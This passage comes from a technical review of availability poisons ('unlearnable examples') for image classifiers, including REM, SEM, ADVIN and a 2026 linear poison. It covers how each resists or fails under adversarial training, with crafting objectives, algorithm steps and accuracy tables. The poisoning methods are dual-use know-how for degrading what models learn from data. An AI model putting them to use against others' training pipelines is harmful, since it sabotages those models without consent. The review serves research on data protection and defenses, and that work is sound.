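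They trained ResNet-18 on each of the five heuristic poisons with a range of training radii. The best radius was about 0.4 for the shared patterns P3 and P4 and about 0.25 for the image-by-image noise of P1 and P2. A radius of 0.1 was enough to remove much of the harm from P5. Smaller radii left too much of the poison's effect in place, while larger ones slightly lowered accuracy.

All of these radii are below 0.5, the smallest radius for which the theorem gives a guarantee. As the radius grows, the network relies less on the noise, but also less on the non-robust features that help it classify clean images. Once the poison has lost most of its effect, increasing the radius further mainly reduces the use of those helpful features. Accuracy can therefore peak at a radius too small for the guarantee to hold.

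In the worked example, a training radius half the poison radius was also enough to defeat the reversing poison, the one P1 most resembles. The example is too simple for this to count as a successful prediction, but it shows how a trainer can defeat a poison even when the training radius is too small to reach the clean image.

### Tests by the designers of EM and error-maximizing noise

The researchers who introduced the two main kinds of noise also tested adversarial training against their own poisons. Fowl and colleagues report that adversarial training is effective against the EM noise of Huang and colleagues. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* notes that this noise does not effectively lower the loss that adversarial training minimizes.

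Fowl and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on targeted error-maximizing noise at 8/255. It reached 83.01% accuracy, averaged over five runs, while standard training on the same poison gave 7.25%. They also tried six other defenses, including random noise, blurring and several ways of mixing or cutting up the images. The best of these, a training method from privacy research that limits the gradients and adds noise to them, reached 24.61%. Random noise gave 6.55%, lower than standard training.

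Another of their measurements helps explain why the search in adversarial training works so well here. After standard training on error-maximizing noise, a ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals. For this network, the clean originals are adversarial examples. They lie within 8/255 of the training images and have a high loss, so PGD is likely to find them or other images with a loss just as high. Training on the images it finds then corrects the network's errors around the clean images.

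Fowl and colleagues listed as one of their method's two main limitations that adversarial training works against it. They added that this limitation appeared to apply to every availability attack on deep networks up to then.

### A linear poison from 2026

Later poisons that ignore adversarial training have mostly met the same fate. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, start from the finding that a linear classifier can read the labels from many poisons, and use a linear classifier $g$ as the crafting model. They first train it on the clean images. For each image $x$ with label $y$ they then choose $\delta$ to solve

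$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \lambda\,L\big(g(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x-\delta),u\big),$$

and release $x-\delta$ as the poisoned image. The first term makes the label easy to read from $\delta$ alone. In the second term, $u$ gives every class the same probability and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. This term makes the released image uninformative to the linear classifier. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9. Subtracting $\delta$ cancels the clues that a linear model could have found in the image, and leaves a pattern that predicts the label in reverse.

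The whole procedure takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, versus roughly 11 hours for TAP. Under standard training, the poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. To find out what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. In 96.36% of cases, the network predicted the label of the training image the noise came from.

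They then ran adversarial training with four radii and, importantly, did the same on clean data. The poison radius was 8/255 throughout.

| Training radius | Clean data | Poisoned data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.11 | 12.77 | −79.34 |
| 2/255 | 88.31 | 78.15 | −10.16 |
| 4/255 | 86.41 | 83.36 | −3.05 |
| 8/255 | 80.59 | 79.25 | −1.34 |
| 16/255 | 60.15 | 58.23 | −1.92 |

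Adversarial training with a radius a quarter of the poison radius restored 65 points of accuracy. When the two radii were equal, the poison still lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Accuracy on poisoned data was highest at a training radius of 4/255, again half the poison radius, because raising it to 8/255 reduced the poison's effect by another 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on clean data by almost six.

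Finding that best radius requires some clean labeled images. If the trainer held back part of the poisoned data to compare models, the held-back images would carry the noise too. A network that had learned only the noise would then probably score well, and standard training would look like the best choice.

Liu and colleagues consider the result a practical victory for their poison, since the trainer has to use resource-intensive adversarial training and still doesn't fully recover the accuracy of a clean model. Accuracy in the 8/255 row is 12.9 points lower than with standard training on clean data, but adversarial training would have lowered accuracy by 11.5 points on clean data as well.

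They ran the same sweep on several older poisons. With a training radius of 8/255, the shortfall from the clean AT baseline was 0.4 points for EM noise, 0.8 for the synthetic patches that Yu and colleagues generated without a network, and 2.8 for TAP. It was 3.1 for NTGA, which computes its noise from a mathematical model of how very wide networks train. (With a training radius of 2/255, TAP and NTGA did more harm, costing about 8 and 9 points.)

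Two poisons from 2022 were noticeably more effective. SEP, which computes noise against several snapshots of a crafting model saved during its training, lowered accuracy by 8.4 points at 8/255. Autoregressive noise, which computes each pixel's noise from its neighbors' noise by a fixed rule, lowered it by 8.9. Liu and colleagues describe all the poisons they tested, apart from one designed against adversarial training, as performing similarly under the defense. That seems too generous to the defense, since these two lowered accuracy about six times as much as the linear poison did.

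The autoregressive poison may fall outside the trainer's ball, because its $\ell_2$ radius of 1 allows some color values to change by more than 8/255. SEP's noise stays within 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the theorem applies in full. The loss of 8.4 points doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee for CIFAR-10 is weak enough to permit much larger losses. But it shows that covering the poison radius does not always restore the clean AT baseline, even when the poison wasn't designed to defeat adversarial training.

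At 16/255, networks trained on SEP and autoregressive noise were 3.1 and 4.1 points more accurate than those trained on clean data. Perhaps these poisons, like P2, strengthen some useful features enough that the features survive adversarial training. The differences could also reflect unstable training, since clean data gives only 60% accuracy at this radius.

### The Bayes-error poison and the choice of baseline

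One poison seems at first to resist adversarial training much better. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to make the classes overlap instead of giving the network a shortcut. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on it, so a poison that truly raised it would limit every training method on the poisoned data.

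No one can compute the Bayes error of photographs directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it. They extract features from each image with a ResNet-18, then estimate the probability of each class from the labels of all the other images, giving more weight to images with similar features. If the most likely class has a probability of 80%, the estimated error for that image is 20%. They then use projected gradient steps to perturb the images, within 8/255, to increase the average estimated error over the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

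This estimate depends on the features of one network. People can still recognize what the poisoned pictures show, so a classifier with a low error rate must exist, and the true Bayes error must be much lower than 24.5%. The poison still works under standard training, where it reduced accuracy from 95.12% to 28.12%.

Under PGD adversarial training, accuracy on clean test images was 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "21.5% lower" than training on the original examples and conclude that the model is largely unusable in practice. The 21.5% appears to be a relative drop, like the other figures in their paper. Accuracy fell from 95.12% to 74.5%, a drop of 20.6 percentage points, or about 21.7% of the original accuracy.

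The larger problem is the baseline. The 95.12% comes from standard training on clean data, so the comparison changes both the data and the training method. Write $A_{\text{ST}}$ and $A_{\text{AT}}$ for the natural accuracy after standard and adversarial training, $D$ for the clean data and $\hat D$ for the poisoned data. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{ST}}(D)-A_{\text{AT}}(\hat D)=\big[A_{\text{ST}}(D)-A_{\text{AT}}(D)\big]+\big[A_{\text{AT}}(D)-A_{\text{AT}}(\hat D)\big].$$

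The first bracket is the drop in accuracy from using adversarial training on clean data, so it does not depend on the poison. Only the second bracket measures the poison's remaining effect on the defended model, and computing it requires the clean AT baseline, $A_{\text{AT}}(D)$.

For the 2026 linear poison at a training radius of 8/255, 11.5 points of the 12.9-point total drop come from adversarial training and 1.3 from the poison (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). At 16/255, the total drop is 33.9 points, with 32.0 from adversarial training and 1.9 from the poison. If standard training were the baseline, the poison would appear much stronger at 16/255 because the whole drop would be attributed to it.

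Zhang and colleagues give a poison radius of 8/255, but they don't state the training radius or a clean baseline for adversarial training when discussing the 74.5% accuracy. Baselines from other papers allow only a rough estimate of the poison's effect. If the training radius was also 8/255, the poison would have lowered accuracy by 6.1 points from the 80.59% that Liu and colleagues measured on clean data, or by 10.7 points from the 85.18% that Tao and colleagues measured. If the training radius was 16/255, the model would be 14 points more accurate than Liu and colleagues' clean baseline for that radius, and the test would provide no evidence that the poison resists adversarial training.

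The two baselines at 8/255 differ by 4.6 points, even though both come from PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Details such as the number of training epochs can change accuracy as much as many of these poisons do, so a clean AT baseline should come from the same code and settings as the poisoned run. Fowl and colleagues instead compared their 83.01% with 94.56% from standard training on clean data, and concluded that no defense effectively recovered the accuracy of a clean model. Their result falls between the two borrowed baselines, so the poison's remaining effect may well have been close to zero.

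Standard training on clean data is still a reasonable comparison for a data owner who wants to know how much worse off a stranger is with the poisoned pictures than with the originals. The accuracy lost to the defense counts as part of that harm if the stranger would otherwise have used standard training, but not if they wanted a robust model anyway. In either case, the total drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the poison's effect survives adversarial training.

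The Bayes-error method and SEP are among the more promising candidates for real resistance of the poisons tested here, but the evidence for the Bayes-error method is weaker. An effect of 6 to 11 points would be several times that of the linear poison at the same radius. Training on clean CIFAR-10 with the same code would confirm or rule out such an effect.

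## Robust error-minimizing noise (2022)

Most of the poisons tested so far were optimized against a trainer who uses the data as given. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Shaopeng Fu and colleagues optimized the noise against a trainer who uses adversarial training. When the training radius is half the poison radius, their robust error-minimizing noise (REM) lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 41 points, while ordinary EM noise lowers it by less than one point.

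### Why EM noise fails

EM noise brings the loss close to zero only at the poisoned image. Nothing in the EM procedure keeps the loss low in the rest of the ball that adversarial training searches.

Fu and colleagues checked this by recording the training loss on clean and EM images at several training radii. EM noise lowered the loss less under adversarial training than under standard training. As the radius grew, the loss curve for EM images eventually coincided with the one for clean images. This suggests the network had as much to learn from the EM images as from the clean ones.

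### The min-min-max objective

The remedy is to include the trainer's inner maximization in the crafting of the noise. Write $\delta_i$ for the noise on image $x_i$ and $\xi_i$ for the perturbation that a simulated adversarial trainer adds afterwards. REM noise solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \max_{\|\xi_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\xi_i),\,y_i\big).$$

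The crafting radius $\varepsilon_c$ limits the size of the simulated trainer's adversarial perturbations. With $\varepsilon_c=0$, the maximization disappears and the objective is the same as for EM noise. With a larger $\varepsilon_c$, the poisoner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst perturbation within that radius.

The poison radius has to be larger than the crafting radius. Fu and colleagues point out that if $\varepsilon_p\le\varepsilon_c$, then for any network

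$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \max_{\|\xi_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\xi_i),\,y_i\big)\ \ge\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The simulated trainer can cancel any noise the poisoner picks by choosing $\xi_i=-\delta_i$, which recovers the clean image, so the noise can't push the worst-case loss below the clean loss. The 2021 bound uses the same argument for the real trainer.

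If the poison radius is 8/255 and the crafting radius is 4/255, the simulated trainer can't cancel all of the noise. Where the noise has raised a color value by 8 steps, the trainer can lower it by at most 4, so a shift of at least 4 steps remains. REM is designed so that the remaining noise is enough to predict the label.

Fu and colleagues also conclude from the inequality that noise with $\varepsilon_p\le\varepsilon_c$ would fail even against standard training. This doesn't follow, because the inequality concerns the highest loss in a ball, while standard training uses only the loss at the center, which the noise may still make very low.

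REM is consistent with the 2021 bound, which applies only when the training radius is at least as large as the poison radius. The method relies on the real trainer choosing a radius close to $\varepsilon_c$, which leaves the clean image outside the trainer's ball.

### The algorithm

Noise that solves this objective turns out to be fragile, since it loses its effect under adversarial training if the trainer also flips and crops the images at random. Fu and colleagues therefore average the loss over random transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation that other researchers had developed to make adversarial examples survive changes of viewpoint and the like. If $t$ is a transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, the noise on each image now solves

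$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\ \max_{\|\xi_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c} L\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\xi_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For CIFAR-10, $T$ consists of the trainer's usual augmentations, which are a random horizontal flip and a random crop after adding 4 pixels of padding on each side. The crafting model is a ResNet-18 trained for 5,000 iterations, each on a batch of 128 images, as follows.

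1. Start with new noise for every image in the batch.
2. Draw five random transformations of the noisy images. For each one, run ten PGD steps to find the perturbation within $\varepsilon_c$ that raises the loss the most.
3. Average the five gradients of the loss with respect to the noise. Move the noise one step in the direction that lowers the loss, and project it back within $\varepsilon_p$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise has moved ten times.
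5. Draw one more transformation, find the worst perturbation for it, and update the weights of the crafting model on the result.

After training, the poisoner freezes the crafting model and uses steps 1 to 4 to compute the final noise for every image.

Step 3 requires the gradient of a maximum that has no formula. Fu and colleagues approximate this gradient by holding the perturbation from PGD fixed and differentiating the loss at that point, much as adversarial training does when it updates a network's weights.

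The nested loops make REM slow. Each batch requires 500 PGD steps for the simulated trainer alone (ten noise updates, with five transformations per update and ten steps per transformation). Training the crafting model took 22.6 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.4 hours for EM noise.

### Results up to half the poison radius

The table gives the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for a poison radius of 8/255. Fu and colleagues generated all the poisons themselves, including the older ones. The last four rows are for REM noise with different crafting radii.

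| Poison | Standard training | Training radius 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 90.90 | 89.51 |
| EM | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 87.71 | 88.62 |
| TAP | 22.51 | 92.16 | 90.53 | 89.55 | 88.02 |
| NTGA | 16.27 | 41.53 | 85.13 | 89.41 | 88.96 |
| REM, $\varepsilon_c$ = 1/255 | 13.05 | 14.28 | 29.78 | 73.08 | 86.34 |
| REM, $\varepsilon_c$ = 2/255 | 20.60 | 22.60 | 25.41 | 46.18 | 75.14 |
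| REM, $\varepsilon_c$ = 3/255 | 20.67 | 25.11 | 27.29 | 30.85 | 47.51 |
| REM, $\varepsilon_c$ = 4/255 | 27.09 | 28.21 | 30.69 | 35.80 | 48.16 |

At a training radius of 4/255, the older poisons all leave accuracy within 1.5 points of the clean AT baseline, while REM with a crafting radius of 4/255 reduces it to 41 points below the baseline. At a training radius of 2/255, all four versions of REM keep accuracy between 25% and 31%.

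Each version of REM stops working when the training radius is well above the crafting radius. Noise with a crafting radius of 1/255 holds accuracy to 30% at a training radius of 2/255, but accuracy reaches 73% at 3/255. A larger crafting radius extends protection to larger training radii but weakens the noise at smaller ones. Under standard training, accuracy rises from 13% to 27% as the crafting radius goes from 1/255 to 4/255. Fu and colleagues recommend a crafting radius of half the poison radius.

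The method needs both the simulated trainer and the random transformations. Adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 reached 89.15% accuracy against noise made with the transformations alone and 89.41% against noise made with the simulated trainer alone, compared with 89.51% on clean data. Noise made without the transformations still reduced the accuracy of standard training to 18.55%, although Fu and colleagues say it gives no protection at all. Standard training used the same random flips and crops, so defeating this noise took adversarial training as well as augmentation.

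On CIFAR-100, REM reduced accuracy at 4/255 from 64.50% to 27.10%, while EM noise left it at 63.43%. REM's effect was smaller on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where it reduced accuracy from 66.62% to 41.66%.

Fu and colleagues also tried adversarial training in other norms, on poisons with a radius of 16/255. With an $\ell_2$ training radius of 100/255, REM lowered accuracy from 89.91% to 62.76%, and EM noise lowered it to 82.55%. An $\ell_2$ ball of that radius is far too small to contain such a poison, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 887/255 if it changes every color value by 16/255.

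### Other networks and partly clean data

Fu and colleagues computed the noise on ResNet-18 and adversarially trained four other networks on it at a radius of 4/255. The noise worked about equally well on two architectures similar to ResNet-18, reducing accuracy from 89.79% on clean data to 40.65% for ResNet-50 and from 91.21% to 48.39% for a wide ResNet. It was less effective on VGG-16, an older design, where accuracy fell from 87.51% to 65.23%.

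REM hardly affected DenseNet-121, whose accuracy was 81.48% with the poison and 83.27% without it. On CIFAR-100, the network did slightly better with the poison. Fu and colleagues suggest this may be partly due to a limitation of DenseNet-121 itself, which also generalized worse than the other networks after adversarial training on clean data. With both radii doubled, REM lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy from 75.75% to 58.70%, a much smaller drop than the 48 points ResNet-18 lost in the same test.

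Like other availability poisons, REM is less effective when some of the training data are clean. With 80% of the training images poisoned, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 88.09% accuracy, 1.4 points below training on entirely clean data. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 79.41%, so the poisoned images added almost nine points, compared with the ten they would have added if clean. An owner whose pictures make up only part of a dataset therefore gets very little protection at this training radius.

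With the training radius reduced to 2/255, training on the same mixture gave 82.98% accuracy and training on the clean fifth alone gave 83.37%, so the poisoned images did not help the trainer. The pattern was the same at a poison radius of 16/255, where the poisoned images did not help at a training radius of 4/255 but added about seven points at 8/255. REM thus protects individual images when the training radius is at most about a quarter of the poison radius. At half the poison radius, its protection depends on the trainer having little or no clean data.

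### Stable error-minimizing noise

REM uses adversarial perturbations both when it adjusts the noise and when it updates the crafting model. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested which of the two matters by removing each in turn and adversarially training a ResNet-18 on the resulting noise at 4/255.

| Perturbation used when adjusting the noise | Perturbation used when updating the crafting model | Crafting time | Accuracy |
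|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (original REM) | Adversarial | 22 h | 46.72 |
| Adversarial | None | 15 h | 88.28 |
| None | Adversarial | 6 h | 37.90 |
| Random (SEM) | Adversarial | 6 h | 30.26 |

REM's poison did almost no harm when the crafting model was not adversarially trained. Removing the adversarial perturbations from the noise step, however, made the poison more harmful and cut the computing time by about three quarters.

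Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that PGD produces similar perturbations throughout crafting, and that the noise therefore becomes fitted to them and fails against the more varied perturbations that arise when someone trains on the data. Their method, stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), replaces the PGD perturbation in the noise step with a random one drawn uniformly from within the crafting radius. The crafting model still trains on adversarial examples.

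Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They replaced PGD with other attacks and left the rest of REM unchanged. FGSM, which takes a single step, improved the poison, reducing accuracy to 40.95%. APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, made the poison nearly ineffective, with accuracy at 80.87%. Solving the inner maximization more exactly evidently does not make better noise. TPGD, which tries to change the network's output as much as possible instead of raising the loss on the correct label, reduced accuracy to 33.19%. SEM reduced it to 29.53% in the same comparison, so a different attack would have given REM most of SEM's advantage, though not its speed.

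As further evidence, they report that across snapshots of a crafting run, the poison's effect rose with the robustness of the crafting model (a correlation of 0.96) and fell with the robustness of the noise (−0.59). These correlations are hard to interpret because the appendix pseudocode computes each kind of robustness by the procedure that the main text defines for the other. The comparison of the four variants is much better evidence.

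SEM is more effective than REM in nearly all the tests that Liu, Xu and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, with matching crafting and training radii, accuracy was 11.49% with SEM and 25.41% with REM at 2/255, and 31.92% and 48.16% at 4/255. On CIFAR-100 the figures at 4/255 were 20.25% and 27.10%, and on the ImageNet subset 37.82% and 41.66%. The REM and clean-data figures exactly match those of Fu and colleagues, so they probably come from the earlier paper rather than from new runs.

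Liu, Xu and colleagues may also have taken REM's timings from Fu and colleagues instead of measuring them. They report 5.78 hours for SEM on CIFAR-10 and 22.6 hours for REM, which is exactly the figure Fu and colleagues measured on a different GPU. For the ImageNet subset, they give REM's time as 5.2 hours, whereas Fu and colleagues measured 51.2. SEM does save time because it skips the 500 PGD steps per batch, but the reported speedup of 3.9 times is only approximate.

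The choice of radius matters more for SEM than Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest. They say that protection drops slightly when the random perturbation's radius differs from the trainer's. At a training radius of 4/255, however, accuracy was 31.92% with a matching random radius, 62.09% with 3/255 and 35.63% with 2/255. The reported variation between repeated runs is at most a few points. The radius alone is unlikely to make accuracy rise and then fall like this, so the result may depend on chance differences between batches of noise.

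SEM doesn't always transfer to other networks better than REM. On CIFAR-10, it reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 44.37%, about 21 points lower than REM did. On CIFAR-100, the same network reached 57.11% with SEM, almost its clean accuracy of 57.14%, while REM reduced it to 48.85%. DenseNet-121 resisted SEM almost as well as it resisted REM, reaching 77.85% on CIFAR-10 with SEM.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested face recognition, the use that data owners care about most. They used 120 photographs of each of ten people, with 1,020 photographs for training and 180 for testing. At a training radius of 4/255, accuracy was 50.56% after training on clean photographs, 11.48% with REM and 11.11% with SEM. Guessing would score 10%. Plain EM noise also worked well here, reducing accuracy to 19.72%. The dataset is too small to reveal much about the difference between the methods.

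A few clean images can help the trainer even without being in the training set. When clean images made up half of the set used to decide when to stop training, accuracy on SEM data rose from 31.92% to 57.48% in most runs. Networks evidently learn something useful from the SEM data at some point and lose it if training continues.

### Tests beyond half the poison radius

Fu and colleagues report accuracies for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training only up to a training radius of half the poison radius, and Liu, Xu and colleagues do the same. Two papers from 2026 go further. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods at four training radii. Liu and colleagues, who designed the 2026 linear poison, included REM in their comparison. Both papers used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and a poison radius of 8/255.

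| Training radius | Clean data (Zhu) | REM (Zhu) | SEM (Zhu) | Clean data (linear-poison paper) | REM (linear-poison paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 30.64 | 19.41 | 88.31 | 29.01 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 39.45 | 29.77 | 86.41 | 42.84 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 81.91 | 86.82 | – | – |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 85.99 | 85.99 | 80.59 | 82.67 |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 60.15 | 62.88 |

Both papers confirm the original claims at radii up to 4/255. The results agree more closely for REM than for plain EM noise. At a training radius of 2/255, the three accuracy figures for models trained on REM lie between 29% and 31%, taking Fu and colleagues' version with a crafting radius of 4/255. For models trained on plain EM noise, accuracy was 53% in Zhu and colleagues' test, 71% in Fu and colleagues' and 87% in the linear-poison paper.

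At 8/255, where the 2021 bound applies, accuracy with either method is one or two points higher than on clean data. The same happened with P2, the poison that pushes each image further toward its own class, perhaps for a similar reason. An adversarially trained crafting model relies on robust features, so noise that lowers its loss probably strengthens some features that also help on clean images.

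More surprisingly, most of the protection is already gone at 6/255, where the bound doesn't apply. SEM lowers accuracy by 60 points at a training radius of 4/255 but by less than one point at 6/255. Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 6/255 lowers accuracy on clean data by 2.2 points and raises it on SEM data by 57 points. The linear worked example would not have predicted this, because under its rule a feature that exists only in the noise keeps some weight until the training radius reaches the full poison radius. The crafting radius is one likely reason the protection fails earlier. If Zhu and colleagues used the recommended 4/255, their noise wasn't optimized to withstand perturbations of 6/255.

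Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, report less clear results. They write that REM defeated adversarial training as a defense, which is true only at small training radii. In their CIFAR-10 test, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 59.12% accuracy on REM data and 32.43% on SEM data, averaged over three runs. They follow the code released by Tao and colleagues but do not state the training radius or a clean AT baseline. The SEM figure is close to what other papers report at 4/255, but plain EM noise gave 69.72%, well below the 84% to 89% in other papers at that radius, so other training details probably differed too.

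Their results for a second network, VGG-19, add to the doubts about transfer. VGG-19 trained on SEM's poisoned data reached 65.03% accuracy, double the ResNet-18 figure and slightly worse for the poisoner than REM's 63.54%. SEM's large advantage on ResNet-18 may therefore depend on the trainer using the same architecture as the poisoner.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping data out of models, describes a later method called Segue, which trains a separate network to generate noise that resists adversarial training, JPEG compression and data augmentation.

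A data owner can also respond to a larger training radius by making the noise larger. With a poison radius of 16/255 and a crafting radius of 8/255, Fu and colleagues reduced accuracy at a training radius of 8/255 from 84.79% to 36.37%. Part of this drop comes from the larger poison radius alone, since plain EM noise at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 64.71%. The changes are twice as large as the customary limit and easier to see, but defending against them sacrifices more accuracy. Covering the whole poison would require a training radius of 16/255, at which the clean AT baseline in the linear-poison paper was only 60%. If the pattern at 8/255 holds, about 12/255 might be enough.

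## Adversarially inducing noise (2021)

REM withstands adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 if its own radius is 16/255. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Zhirui Wang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang, 2021) uses a poison radius twice as large, 32/255, and error-maximizing instead of error-minimizing noise. The paper calls this adversarially inducing noise (ADVIN). A network trained adversarially at 8/255 on data with this noise has almost no robust accuracy on clean test images.

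### Three choices in the design

Like TAP, ADVIN pushes each image toward a wrong class and keeps its true label. Zhirui Wang and colleagues found that three choices determine whether such noise remains effective against adversarial training.

The crafting model has to be adversarially trained. TAP uses a model from standard training, so its noise consists mostly of non-robust features, which adversarial training discards. An adversarially trained model relies on robust features, so noise that changes its prediction must add robust features of the wrong class. The trainer's small perturbations can't remove these features, and the network learns to associate them with the wrong label.

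This probably works only with a large poison radius, because adversarially trained models are designed to resist small changes. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that Fowl and colleagues had also tried adversarially trained crafting models, but without producing an effective attack. They attribute the failure mainly to error-maximizing noise. But ADVIN also uses error-maximizing noise, so the customary radius of 8/255 may have mattered just as much.

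Each true class also needs one fixed wrong target class, as in TAP. Random targets fail because the added features no longer indicate the label. Added cat features, for example, would appear in images of all nine other classes, so finding them in an image would raise the probability of "dog" only from one in ten to one in nine. Choosing the class that the crafting model considers least likely fails for a similar reason. That class can differ between two dog images, and images of several classes may share it, so the added features don't identify a single label.

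Finally, the poisoner retrains the crafting model on the poisoned data before computing the final noise. This step reduced the trained network's robust accuracy from 31.4% to 0.6%. Retraining teaches the crafting model the wrong associations, which makes it more similar to the network the trainer will end up with than a model trained only on clean data.

### Results at a training radius of 8/255

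Zhirui Wang and colleagues tested ADVIN on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 85.14% natural and 51.71% robust accuracy with clean data, but 56.52% and 0.57% with ADVIN. The defended network was thus about as easy to fool as one from standard training, which typically has a robust accuracy of zero, and far less accurate on unchanged images.

Much of this effect comes from the size of the noise. Plain EM noise with the same radius of 32/255 reduced robust accuracy to 13.34%, a drop three quarters as large as ADVIN's. At the usual radius of 8/255, EM noise has no such effect. The table compares results from three papers, all at a training radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the clean AT baseline, then the accuracy after training on the poison.

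| Poison | Poison radius | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM (Tao and colleagues, 2022) | 8/255 | 82.17 → 83.67 | 50.63 → 50.74 |
| EM (*Robust Unlearnable Examples*) | 16/255 | 84.79 → 64.71 | – |
| REM (*Robust Unlearnable Examples*) | 16/255 | 84.79 → 36.37 | – |
| EM (Zhirui Wang and colleagues) | 32/255 | – | 51.71 → 13.34 |
| ADVIN (Zhirui Wang and colleagues) | 32/255 | 85.14 → 56.52 | 51.71 → 0.57 |

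EM noise is crafted without an adversarially trained model, so damaging adversarial training at this radius doesn't strictly require one, though error-maximizing noise may. The retraining step matters more than the comparison with clean data suggests. The 0.6% matches the main result, so the 31.4% probably also refers to a radius of 32/255. If so, ADVIN without retraining would have been weaker than plain EM noise of the same size.

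ADVIN also lowers natural accuracy less than REM does, by 29 points compared with 48, even though REM used half the poison radius. The two papers have nearly the same clean baseline, so differences in training are unlikely to explain a gap this large. A data owner who wants to make pictures useless for ordinary recognition would do better with REM, which also changes them less. ADVIN's advantage, if any, is in destroying robustness.

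### What the larger radius makes possible

Zhirui Wang and colleagues emphasize that the network's robust accuracy was above 90% on the poisoned training images but below 1% on clean test images. The point-by-point proof of the 2021 bound shows how much of this gap depends on the poison being larger than the training radius.

When the poisoner and the trainer use the same perturbation radius, the ball the trainer searches around each poisoned image includes the clean original. If that search always found the worst perturbation, robust training accuracy above 90% would mean that the network classified more than 90% of the clean originals correctly. ADVIN's network classified only 56.52% of clean test images correctly, so its accuracy would have to be at least 33 points lower on new clean images than on the clean originals of its training images.

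Poor generalization seems unlikely to explain such a gap. More likely, ADVIN's network also misclassifies many of the clean originals, as networks did after standard training on the poison of Fowl and colleagues. This is possible because the originals lie outside the trainer's ball. Where the noise has shifted a color value by 32 steps, the trainer can undo at most 8, and the remaining 24 are three times the most that a poison is usually allowed to shift a value.

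The 0.57% figure measures accuracy under attack, which the bound does not cover even at equal radii. A guarantee would require a training radius of 40/255 to cover the poison and a test-time attack of 8/255 combined.

The worked example from the 2021 bound suggests why an attack with features of the wrong class needs so much room. There, adversarial training on clean data keeps a feature only if its mean $\mu$ is larger than $\varepsilon_a$. To make the trainer use such a feature in reverse, the poisoner has to push its mean past zero and then more than $\varepsilon_a$ beyond, which requires

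$$\varepsilon_p>\mu+\varepsilon_a>2\varepsilon_a.$$

The poisoner can thus reverse a robust feature only with a radius more than twice the trainer's. Against a training radius of 8/255, noise of 16/255 is not enough, while noise of 32/255 can reverse robust features with means of up to 24/255. Adding a pattern that clean images lack is easier, since any poison radius above $\varepsilon_a$ is enough. The example uses a linear classifier rather than a deep network, but it fits the finding that REM, which makes the labels easier to predict, lowers natural accuracy more with less noise.

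A poison radius much larger than the training radius does not guarantee that the poison works, however. On CIFAR-100, EM noise with a radius of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of standard training to 1.60%. With adversarial training at a radius of 1/255, accuracy was 71.47%, compared with 71.90% on clean data, according to *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Adversarial training removed almost all of the poison's effect even though the clean images were far outside the trainer's perturbation ball. A larger poison radius allows patterns that can survive the trainer's perturbations, but the noise still has to contain them.

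Zhirui Wang and colleagues also tested adversarial training at the same radius as the poison, 32/255. Accuracy was 32.53% with ADVIN and 34.50% with clean data, so the poison lowered accuracy by only about two points. But few trainers would choose a defense that produces such a poor model even from clean images. Training at 16/255 still leaves the model vulnerable, since ADVIN lowers performance at that radius too.

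### Whether the noise is still imperceptible

Zhirui Wang and colleagues use a radius of 32/255, four times the usual limit for poisons. This lets the poisoner change every color value by up to an eighth of its full range. They argue that the changes remain imperceptible.

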